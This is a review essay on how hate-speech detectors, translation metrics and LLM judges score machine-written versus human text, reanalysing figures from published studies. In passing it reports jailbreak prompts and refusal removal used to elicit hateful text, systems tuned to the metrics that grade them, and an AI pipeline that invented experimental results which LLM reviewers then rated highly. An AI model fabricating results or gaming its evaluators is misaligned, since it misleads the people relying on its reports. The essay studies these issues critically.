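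An older paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite error, false alarms, in Perspective, a free Google service trained on online comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 61 papers that used Perspective to judge language models. The 2021 experiment reduced the toxicity of a small language model in several ways and had at least three people rate each sampled text. Perspective's average scores ranked the resulting models much as the raters did. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false alarms. One reason is that false alarms easily outnumber real cases once a model rarely writes anything toxic. Another is that Perspective relied on shortcut features. For one heavily filtered model, 30% of the texts that scored above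 0.5 contained the word "gay".

### The HateBench comparison

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared hate-speech detectors on human and machine text. They gave six language models short prompts such as "Say something positive about" or "Say something toxic about" one of 34 identity groups. They used each prompt alone and with two jailbreak prompts, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Three of the researchers labeled the 11,016 outputs. After they removed refusals, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 harmless posts remained. The human text came from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a collection of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments.

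They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is close to 1 only if precision and recall are both high. Shen and colleagues calculate F1 separately for hateful and harmless posts and report the average, called macro-averaged F1.

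| Detector | Learned from | GPT-3.5 | Baichuan2 | GPT-4 | OPT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Online comments | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.621 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.658 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| Detoxify Original | Wikipedia comments | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.595 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | Wikipedia and Civil Comments | 0.700 | 0.759 | 0.584 | 0.706 | 0.543 |
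| LFTW | Posts written to fool a detector | 0.844 | 0.895 | 0.710 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
| TweetHate | Tweets | 0.840 | 0.917 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| HSBERT | Tweets | 0.813 | 0.885 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Twitter and Gab posts | 0.773 | 0.849 | 0.613 | 0.653 | 0.558 |

Counting Vicuna and Dolly2, which the table omits, there are 48 detector-model pairings. In 46 of them, the detector scored higher on the model's posts than on the human comments. The exceptions are Perspective on GPT-4 and TweetHate on OPT.

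### What went wrong on GPT-4's posts

Most detectors did much worse on GPT-4's posts than on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors work less well on posts from newer models, and suggest that the detectors cannot identify hate speech from models with greater ability and a larger vocabulary.

For Perspective, their own figures show something else. It judged 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless posts correctly, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 harmless posts, and from these numbers and the F1 of 0.621 one can work out roughly what Perspective did:

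| GPT-4's posts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 315 | 6 |
| Harmless | 390 | 336 |

Perspective caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful posts, compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's. The whole decline came from false alarms.

Shen and colleagues point to profanity as a likely cause. It appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless posts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 would swear to intensify a compliment, and Perspective may have relied on swearing as a shortcut for detecting hate speech. There is some evidence against this. When the researchers masked words one at a time to see which ones moved the scores most, Perspective's top 15 included no swear words. They were mostly group names, such as "gay" and "whites", and derogatory words, such as "inferior". But masking one swear word in a post that has several may change the score little, so the test could understate the effect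 of swearing.

F1 at a single threshold doesn't show whether a detector scores all model-written posts too high by a similar amount or ranks them in the wrong order, for example by scoring cheerful swearing above polite contempt. A higher threshold would fix the first error but not the second.

The evidence that detectors do worse on newer models is thin, because it rests only on the drop in scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The score of TweetHate, which was trained only on tweets, barely dropped. Six of the eight detectors did better on Baichuan2, from 2023, than on GPT-3.5, from 2022. OPT, also from 2022, was harder than GPT-3.5 for seven of the eight. Its low scores may partly reflect uncertain labels, since the three labelers agreed least on OPT's output (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed most on GPT-4's output, at 0.96, so uncertain labels can't explain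 the drop on GPT-4.

### Rich vocabulary, few insults

Shen and colleagues also attribute the drop to GPT-4's language. Its posts had a higher reading level than GPT-3.5's (about 12 years of American schooling compared with 10) and were harder for a language model to predict. Their type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was also higher, at 0.123 compared with 0.100.

The last figure is weak evidence of a richer vocabulary, because a type-token ratio falls as text accumulates and common words recur. There were 1,047 GPT-4 posts, averaging 48 words, and 1,501 GPT-3.5 posts, averaging 57. If the researchers pooled each model's posts, as ratios this low suggest, the smaller amount of GPT-4 text could account for much of the difference.

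In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) disabled the refusals of several open models and had them rewrite neutral or negative sentences as toxic ones. The models' versions contained between 293 and 386 different insults, compared with 390 in a human-written collection, but the larger difference was in repetition. Qwen3-32B used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Repetition varied by model, and Llama 3 8B's most common word made up about 41% of all uses of its top five, almost the same share as in the human data.

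The two findings are compatible, because a model can use many different words and still repeat the same few insults. Together they could explain Perspective's results on GPT-4. A detector that has learned the common insults would catch nearly all hateful posts that use them, but would also flag harmless posts that do. This is a guess, since Pletenev and colleagues did not test detectors. They trained programs to rewrite toxic text politely, and those trained on machine-written examples did worse on human toxic text than those trained on human examples.

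### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, rescored the original posts and the MHS comments, replacing OpenAI's detector with its successor, omni-Moderation, in the human comparison. The detectors again did much worse on the human comments. Perspective's F1 on them was 0.484, omni-Moderation's 0.520 and TweetHate's 0.663, while all three exceeded 0.9 on GPT-3.5's posts. As before, the detectors scored higher on machine text in 46 of 48 pairings.

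Becker and colleagues describe their F1 scores on human comments as significantly worse than the original ones, by 0.1 or more for most detectors. Much of this gap may come from a different formula. Becker and colleagues use the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which covers only the hateful class, while Shen and colleagues averaged both classes. Applying the one-class formula to the reconstructed counts for Perspective gives about 0.93 on GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on GPT-4, which matches the 0.933 and 0.613 that Becker and colleagues report. The one-class score is usually the lower of the two when hateful comments are a minority. Becker and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1, apparently on the machine-written posts, which would tend to lower the scores on human comments.

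The close match also suggests that Perspective changed little between the two studies, although Google has retrained it without notice before. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which rescoring the same prompts with a later version cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, a notice from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it. After that, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements.

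Becker and colleagues also generated new posts with nine models, but they could not properly test whether detectors do worse on posts from newer models. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful posts, even with the jailbreak prompts. The replicators still conclude that detectors do worse on GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on older models. F1 can't support this conclusion for GPT-5, because a set with no hateful posts can reveal false alarms but can't be used to measure recall.

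### Human comments from a harder collection

The human and machine posts differ in content as well as authorship. Half of the prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, and most of the rest asked for praise, so the machine posts probably include few borderline cases. The human posts, from MHS, are whatever people happened to post. Thousands of crowdworkers rated the comments on ten scales, which the project combined into one continuous score. The *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* describes scores above 0.5 as "approximately" hate speech and those from −1 to 0.5 as neutral or ambiguous. To compute F1, researchers must split the scores into two classes, and many ambiguous comments fall close to the cutoff. The same detector therefore scores higher on a mix of abuse and praise than on comments like these, an effect called range restriction.

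Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, report results that show how much the choice of human collection matters. They tested four detectors on the HateBench posts and three human collections:

| Detector | HateBench posts | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 0.754 | 0.635 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.794 | 0.724 | 0.823 | 0.667 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 |
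| Llama Guard 3 | 0.853 | 0.799 | 0.758 | 0.555 |

MHS was the hardest collection for three of the four detectors. Cardiff-RoBERTa did 14 points better on machine text than on MHS, but 8 points worse than on the Davidson tweets. Training data may explain some of this, since Shen and colleagues found that detectors do best on the collections they were trained on. Still, the machine posts were easier in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so MHS alone doesn't account for the result. Nobody has yet asked people and models to write on the same subjects and had the same raters label both without knowing the source.

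Detectors trained on machine text can also work on human text. *PersonaHate* trained a small detector entirely on posts that eight models wrote in the voices of many different characters. The detector's average F1 over the same four collections was about 0.775, higher than that of three of the four detectors in the table and close to Cardiff-RoBERTa's 0.785.

### Labels from OpenAI, detector from OpenAI

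Becker and colleagues could not label all their new posts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. On those labels, OpenAI's omni-Moderation came first with an F1 of 0.891, ahead of Perspective at 0.835 and TweetHate at 0.824. On the original posts, which people had labeled, TweetHate had been slightly ahead, by 0.844 to 0.838. Becker and colleagues think omni-Moderation's lead likely reflects the fact that OpenAI also made the model that labeled the posts. If the two systems make the same mistakes, those mistakes would be scored as correct.

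GPT-5-mini is also no more accurate than the best detector it was used to grade. Its F1 against the human labels on the original posts was 0.865, compared with 0.864 for TweetHate in the original study. Most of GPT-5-mini's errors on those posts were harmless posts it called hateful. On a sample of 900 new posts, it agreed with human labels 87.6% of the time, but only 64% of the time on OPT's posts.

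This problem makes the ranking of detectors on the new posts unreliable, but it doesn't affect the comparison between human and machine text, because people had labeled both sets. The posts changed along with the labels, so omni-Moderation may lead partly because of the new posts, and not only because it shares a maker with GPT-5-mini. Becker and colleagues could separate these explanations with data they already have, by grading the detectors on the original posts against GPT-5-mini's labels and checking whether omni-Moderation moves into first place.

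## Translation metrics on translations with few errors

Since 2008, WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run a contest in which automatic metrics score translations and the organizers compare the scores with human ratings. Nearly all the texts in this contest have always been machine-written, so the mismatch in translation is mainly between older and newer machine text, not between human and machine text. The newer translations are also much better. Many contain no error that a professional can find, so the metrics have only small differences to detect.

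### Fitting a metric to human ratings

The oldest metrics are not trained. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and chrF does the same with character sequences. BERTScore compares words using vectors from a pretrained network, so a synonym can raise the score.

Learned metrics, by contrast, are fine-tuned on human ratings. COMET-22 is a common one that takes the source text, the translation and a reference. According to *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), it was trained on ratings of WMT translations from 2017 to 2019 and a separate corpus of rated translations. BLEURT-20 was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2019 and some synthetic data. CometKiwi was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22 but needs no reference. In all these ratings, a person gave each translation a single score, usually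 from 0 to 100. The WMT entries from those years predate translation by LLMs, so COMET-22 was trained on the output of much weaker systems than those it is now used to score.

### Counting errors with MQM

A single mark out of 100 doesn't distinguish well between good translations, so WMT's metrics contest moved to Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator highlights each error in the text and labels its category, such as mistranslation or omission, and its severity. The score is the sum of the penalties for these errors. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a minor error adds 1 point, a minor punctuation error 0.1 and a major error 5, while a segment (the sentence or short passage being scored) that is too garbled to analyze gets 25. A translation with two minor errors and one major error therefore has 7 penalty points.

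Error span annotation (ESA) is a simpler variant. The annotator still highlights errors and marks each one as minor or major, but doesn't categorize them. The annotator then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100.

### Error-free translations in 2024

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of translations without any marked error in eight WMT data sets from 2022 and 2023. The share ranged from 19% for Chinese-to-English translations to 63% for chat messages translated into English. In every set, more than half of the translations had no major error.

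They then checked how well metrics ranked English-to-German translations. The table shows rank correlations with MQM scores across all translations, among translations of the same source text, and among the subset of those with no major errors. GEMBA-MQM is an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to mark MQM errors.

| Metric | All translations | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
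| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether metrics give error-free translations a score of at least 0.99, where the maximum is 1. Nine of the 15 metrics did not. Failing this test can be a minor fault, because a metric would also fail if it scored every translation too low by the same amount, and a user could fix that by moving the threshold.

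The other six metrics did use the top of the scale, but made different mistakes. xCOMET-XL and MetricX underestimated many error-free translations, though they rarely gave a flawed one a top score. MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM scored more of the error-free translations correctly but overestimated more of the flawed ones. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance between these two kinds of mistake in every language pair. However, it often marked no errors in GPT-4's translations where human annotators had marked some. It may favor GPT-4's style, or GPT-4 may miss the same errors when judging that it makes when translating.

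These results describe metrics from 2023, and the human labels behind them are less reliable than the term "error-free" suggests. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared three independent rounds of human annotation on WMT data from 2023. The rounds agreed on which segments were error-free with an F1 of only 0.10, and four newer LLMs scored between 0.00 and 0.15 against the human annotators. People also agreed less on minor errors (0.33) than on major ones (0.45), and the LLMs did much worse than people on minor errors (0.12 to 0.17). As translations improve, minor errors have more influence on the ranking, so human scores become less reliable as the differences between translations shrink.

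### Galen's Greek

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) includes two sets of machine translations, and quality varies much more in one set than in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations. The other ten came from *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, a book of recipes for plasters and ointments that had never been translated into English.

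At least two specialists reviewed each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, and they discussed their differences until they agreed. They used a form of MQM that subtracts the penalty points per 100 words from 100:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / words

A 250-word translation with three minor errors and one major error scores 96.8, and one whose only error is critical scores 90.

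The translations of *On Mixtures* were almost uniformly good, with a mean score of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. Those of the drug book had a mean of 79.9 and a standard deviation of 26.2. Zainaldin and colleagues ran seven automatic metrics on both sets. BERTScore's correlation with the experts' scores was 0.85 on the drug book and −0.10 on *On Mixtures*, where none of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the experts' scores. The researchers conclude that the metrics can't distinguish between good translations.

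### How a narrow quality range lowers correlation

A drop from 0.85 to −0.10 looks like a breakdown, but most of it would happen to a metric that hadn't changed at all. Suppose a metric's score is a straight-line function of quality, with slope b, plus a random error with standard deviation e. If quality has standard deviation s, the squared correlation r² is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from quality:

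r² = b²s² / (b²s² + e²)

Now let quality vary less, with standard deviation us, where u is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one. The slope and the error stay the same. Replacing s with us and eliminating b, s and e gives the new correlation:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This is the formula for range restriction. For the two Galen sets, u is 4.8 / 26.2, or about 0.18. With BERTScore's correlation of 0.85, the numerator is 0.156 and the denominator is √(0.2775 + 0.0243), or 0.549, so r' is about 0.28. The next table shows the same calculation for all seven metrics.

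| Metric | Drug book | *On Mixtures*, predicted | *On Mixtures*, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.85 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| COMET | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| METEOR | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| chrF++ | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| BLEU | 0.42 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

For six of the metrics, the observed value is within about 0.2 of the prediction, a difference chance could easily produce with 30 translations. BERTScore falls further short, at −0.10, and the 95% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.27 just excludes the predicted 0.28. But the prediction is also uncertain, since the 0.85 it relies on comes from only 30 translations. Each passage also has three translations, so there are fewer independent observations than the interval assumes. BERTScore may have been somewhat worse on *On Mixtures*, but there is too little data to establish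 that.

Whatever its cause, the fall in correlation makes the metric less reliable for ranking translations. If scores and quality both follow a bell curve, a metric with a correlation of 0.85 ranks the better of two random translations first about 82% of the time. At 0.28, this drops to about 59%, not much better than chance. The metric's errors are the same size as before, but the differences in quality between translations are now smaller than those errors.

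The formula assumes that the slope and the spread of the errors are the same in both sets, but there are reasons to doubt this for Galen. *On Mixtures* had two reference translations, while the drug book had one. Much of the variation in the drug book comes from two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. The six translations of these passages averaged 33.8 and the other 24 averaged 91.4, so a metric could have a high correlation mostly by separating those six from the rest. BERTScore's rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme cases, was lower, at 0.71. Without the two passages, the standard deviation drops to 7.5 and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.42. Zainaldin and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check this.

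The formula also treats the experts' scores as exact measures of quality. When translations differ little in quality, any noise makes up a larger share of the variation in those scores, which lowers the correlation further.

Range restriction could also explain part of what Agrawal and colleagues found. Leaving out translations with major errors lowered COMET's correlation from 0.46 to 0.20. A metric that was equally accurate on both sets would show the same drop if the standard deviation of quality in the smaller set were about 40% of that in the full set. That is plausible, because translations in the full set can have 25 or more penalty points, while those without major errors always have fewer than 5.

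A fall in correlation alone therefore doesn't show that an evaluator has become worse. Researchers would need to compare the slope and the size of the errors in the two sets, since neither depends on how widely quality varies. COMET does have a fault of this kind on the drug book. The specialists gave one of GPT-5's translations a score of 0 because of 13 critical errors, but COMET gave it 73.3, close to its average of 75.1 for GPT-5 on that book. Range restriction can't explain this compression, because quality varied most on that book.

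### Old metrics on LLM translations

Comparing several metrics on the same translations avoids part of the problem, because all of them are then scoring the same range of quality. Freitag and colleagues did this at WMT24 with translations by GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other systems in three language pairs. They measured each metric's agreement with MQM ratings for whole systems and for individual segments, and averaged the results.

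| Metric | Fitted to human ratings? | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | Yes | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | Yes | 0.719 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.688 |
| BLEURT-20 | Yes | 0.686 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.617 |
| chrF | No | 0.608 |
| BLEU | No | 0.589 |

COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 were trained on ratings of systems from 2019 and earlier, yet they matched human judgments of LLM translations better than metrics that weren't trained on ratings. The organizers concluded that fine-tuned metrics still perform well on LLM translations. This is good evidence that training on older machine text can transfer to newer text.

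This result does not show that the metrics can separate near-perfect translations, because the systems varied widely in quality. From English to German, the average penalty ranged from 1.58 points for the best systems to 5.07 for the second-worst and 13.46 for the worst. A metric can do well on such a set of systems and still be of little help in choosing between the top two.

The best systems had caught up with the professional translators who wrote the references. GPT-4's English-to-German translations had an average penalty of 1.58, compared with 1.84 and 2.12 for two human translations. This comparison was unfair to the humans because annotators checked translations of speech against a faulty automatic transcript. But on news, GPT-4 and the better human translation scored almost the same, at 1.39 and 1.38. A metric that rewards closeness to a reference may therefore be comparing a translation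 with a text that is no better.

One response to a narrow quality range is to use harder source texts. According to Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, researchers complained that raters at WMT24 almost always gave the top systems scores between 90 and 100 because the source texts were too easy. The organizers deliberately chose harder texts the next year, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Harder texts should increase the differences in quality between systems, which would raise an evaluator's correlation with human ratings even if the evaluator stayed the same. Correlations from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

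Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLM judges did well at ranking whole systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on individual segments. Both results can hold because a system's score is an average over many segments, which mostly cancels random errors but not a consistent bias for or against a system. The LLM judges may have had noisier segment scores than the baselines but less bias toward particular systems.

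### Selecting translations by metric

Many translation systems now use metrics to choose their output. In quality estimation re-ranking, a system generates several candidate translations and keeps the one that a reference-free metric scores highest. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead keeps the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others according to a metric. The metric used to choose the output will overrate it if the same metric is also used to evaluate the system.

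The candidate with the highest score tends to be better than average, but its score also tends to be too high by luck. Suppose a system writes 16 candidates whose scores follow a bell curve. The highest score will be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. If the metric's correlation with quality among the candidates is 0.2, about what Agrawal and colleagues found for COMET on good translations of the same source, then the chosen translation's quality will be only 0.2 × 1.77, or about 0.35, standard deviations above average. Anyone who took the score at face value would overstate the improvement fivefold.

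Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn of this bias in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. Their automatic ranking combined three learned metrics with two LLM judges, partly to limit the benefit of tuning a system to any one of them. They concede that this defense is imperfect because learned metrics often agree closely with one another. Some entrants had also used the judging method as a reward model to train their systems.

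Their scores for translation into Egyptian Arabic show how much the choice of evaluator can matter:

| Evaluator | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to 0 is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |

For Egyptian Arabic, all three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. In the combined ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first and Gemini eighth. This would be expected if Shy-hunyuan-MT had used learned metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations, but Kocmi and colleagues do not say which systems did so. The LLM judges could equally have scored Gemini too high because it is also an LLM. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025)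 reports that Gemini had the most wins in the human evaluation across all languages, but that overall count doesn't show which scores were right for Egyptian Arabic.

The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems people would rate, since WMT25 could collect human ratings for only about 18 systems per language pair. If the metrics underrated a good system, people might never have rated it. The organizers dropped this step for 2026, and *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) promised a human evaluation of every system.

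### LLM judges pull ahead at WMT26

Results from WMT26, held in October 2026, favor LLM judges for scoring both systems and segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the organizers' figures for eight language pairs. The segment figure measures how well an evaluator predicts the differences between human scores for translations shown on the same screen. The system figure measures how well it ranks the two systems in each pair.

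| Evaluator | Uses a reference? | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The two newest judges beat every metric in the table without seeing a reference. The judge built on Llama 3.3, an older LLM, did worse on segments than COMET-22 and chrF. The learned metrics lost the advantage they had at WMT24. chrF, which only counts matching characters, came close to COMET-22 on segments and beat it on systems.

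The newer translations are only one of several changes since WMT24, so we can't conclude that the learned metrics have become too old for the translations they grade. The eight language pairs include translation into Northern Sámi, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic, for which learned metrics may have had little or no training data. The references now come from corrected machine translations or automatic selection, as WMT (2026) announced, so chrF measures overlap with text that is itself largely machine-written. Annotators also now see three translations side by side when they score them. Isolating the effect of newer translations would require running the old metrics on old and new systems' translations of the same texts, with the same references and raters.

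The translations in WMT26 also contained many errors. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 annotation items, and that 49% of the errors were major. WMT now has a separate contest for the harder problem of evaluating near-perfect translations, in which evaluators must classify segments as error-free or not. An evaluator that produces a score can enter, but its developers must choose the cutoff above which a segment counts as error-free.

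Disagreement among human raters limits how well anyone can measure a judge's ability to make such fine distinctions. The Tencent team asked ten annotators with degrees in English to score three translations each of 217 Chinese or English texts from 0 to 100. The ten scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Ten runs of TransRubric, the team's LLM judge, varied by only 3.3 points, though this consistency doesn't show that its scores were right. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the team averaged the revised scores to get a reference score for each translation. On average, an annotator's ranking of two translations matched the reference ranking in 54.7% of pairs, and TransRubric's matched it in 59.9%. The comparison slightly favored the annotators, because their own scores went into the reference. Since even the annotators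 were close to chance, an agreement rate of 60% could mean that the judge is poor, that the reference scores are noisy, or that many of the translations are about equally good.

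## LLM judges choosing between human and machine writing

At WMT, LLM judges mostly compare machine translations with each other. Elsewhere they choose between a person's writing and a model's, for instance when a shopping assistant reads product ads or a conference uses a model to screen papers. They usually choose the model's text. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the texts are, and studies differ mainly in how well they establish the texts' quality.

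### Summaries of news and how-to articles

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tested nine fairly small judges, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on summaries of articles from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and WikiSum, a collection of how-to guides. Each article came with a human-written summary. LLM judges tend to prefer longer texts, so the researchers kept only the 562 articles whose human summary had between 95 and 105 words and asked language models for summaries of about 100 words. They collected 6,744 machine summaries and more than 94,000 judgements.

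A judge read the article, the human summary and one machine summary, and chose the better one of the two summaries. It then did this again with the summaries in reverse order. Fang and colleagues counted a preference only if the judge chose the same summary both times. If it chose the same position both times, they recorded a tie.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. All of the nine judges except the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, chose the machine summary more often when its wording overlapped less with the human one, as measured by an average of BLEU and ROUGE scores. The preference for machine summaries appeared even when Gemma 3 1B, which is much smaller than most of the judges, had written them.

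The link between how much two summaries overlap and which one a judge prefers is weak evidence of bias, because a judge that correctly recognized better summaries would produce the same pattern. When the summaries share most of their wording, the judge has little basis for preferring either and falls back on the order in which they appear. When they differ more, any consistent preference can show.

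Ordinary machine summaries never scored above 0.55 for overlap, so the researchers also had two models rephrase the human summaries. The judges mostly called these ties. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the machine version less than a quarter of the time once the overlap passed 0.5. A rewrite that keeps the content is a good test for bias toward machine style, because the judge can't prefer the machine text for its content. But the researchers told the models to keep as many long phrases as possible, so these rewrites also kept much of the human style.

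Fang and colleagues collected no human grades, and a judge that prefers the models' summaries to the news summaries may well be right. The news summaries are the highlights that the two outlets published alongside each article. Their writers were not told to cover the main points and key details in 100 words, as the models were.

### Choices that people also made

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of LLMs with those of people. The researchers collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write their own. GPT-4 first reduced each human product ad to a list of features, and the models wrote their ads from that list, so both versions contained much the same facts. The models wrote abstracts from the rest of the paper, and film summaries from only the title and year. The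 same five models then recommended one item from each pair. Thirteen research assistants, six for each collection, also chose between paired descriptions without knowing who had written them.

| Items | Writer | People chose the machine text | LLMs chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
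| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The LLMs chose the machine text more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that six people are too few for a firm baseline, but the gap on products is so large that a bigger panel would probably not remove it.

The product result can also be called an error for a reason that doesn't depend on the panel. Both ads in a pair describe the same product, so a judge choosing on the product alone would pick each about half the time. GPT-4's ads may be better written, but the task was to recommend a product.

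The LLM figures probably understate the preference for machine text, because some judges often chose whichever text came first. Suppose a judge picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of cases, and picks the machine text in 90% of the rest. If each text comes first equally often, the judge picks the machine text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of cases, which looks like a mild preference.

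*Judging the Judges* (2026) isolated one part of the machine style, its Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points). It compared the choices of people and five LLM judges on 30 pairs of texts, each with one version in Markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the judges chose the Markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, though the sample was small. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in fiction, where people rated human and machine stories about equally but an LLM judge strongly favored the machine ones.

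### Simulated peer review

In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated peer review at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They took 100 human papers on ten topics and had a program built on DeepSeek models write a paper for each set of keywords. To save time, the program predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, so the machine papers reported invented results. DeepSeek-R1 then played every role in the review, including three reviewers, the authors replying to them and the chair. The simulation accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

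The machine-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written papers 5.94. This small difference had a large effect on decisions because so many scores were close to 6. 78% of the machine-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of the human-written ones. The pattern held when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers.

The simulated reviewers were reasonably accurate on human papers. In a test on 100 real ICLR submissions, their scores correlated at 0.50 with the official ones and predicted acceptance 73.7% of the time. The test used only rejected papers with official scores of 1 to 4 and accepted ones with scores of 6 to 9. Leaving out the borderline papers widens the quality range, which makes the reviewers look more accurate.

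Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the two papers in the 15 pairs with the widest score gaps. The LLM reviewers had scored the machine paper higher in all 15, but people judged the human paper superior in 56.7% of cases and the machine paper in 33.3%. These percentages fit 30 judgements, with 17 for the human paper, 10 for the machine paper and 3 ties. A split of 17 to 10 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so people may have had no real preference, but they clearly didn't share the LLM reviewers' preference for the machine papers.

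The choice of pairs probably exaggerates the disagreement between people and LLM reviewers, though, because the pairs with the widest gaps are likely to include the LLM reviewers' largest errors in favor of machine papers. The translation with the highest metric score tends to be overrated for the same reason.

The two groups of papers differed in style as well as substance. The machine papers were shorter, with shorter sentences and paragraphs, longer words and fewer subordinate clauses. Distinct words made up 43% of their text, compared with 26% for the human papers, although shorter texts tend to score higher on this measure.

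To test whether wording affected the scores, the researchers had a model polish the phrasing of human papers, one paragraph at a time, without changing the content. Scores rose as the model polished more of each paper. The average went from 5.69 to 5.94 after 40% polishing. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the 0.28-point gap between human and machine papers.

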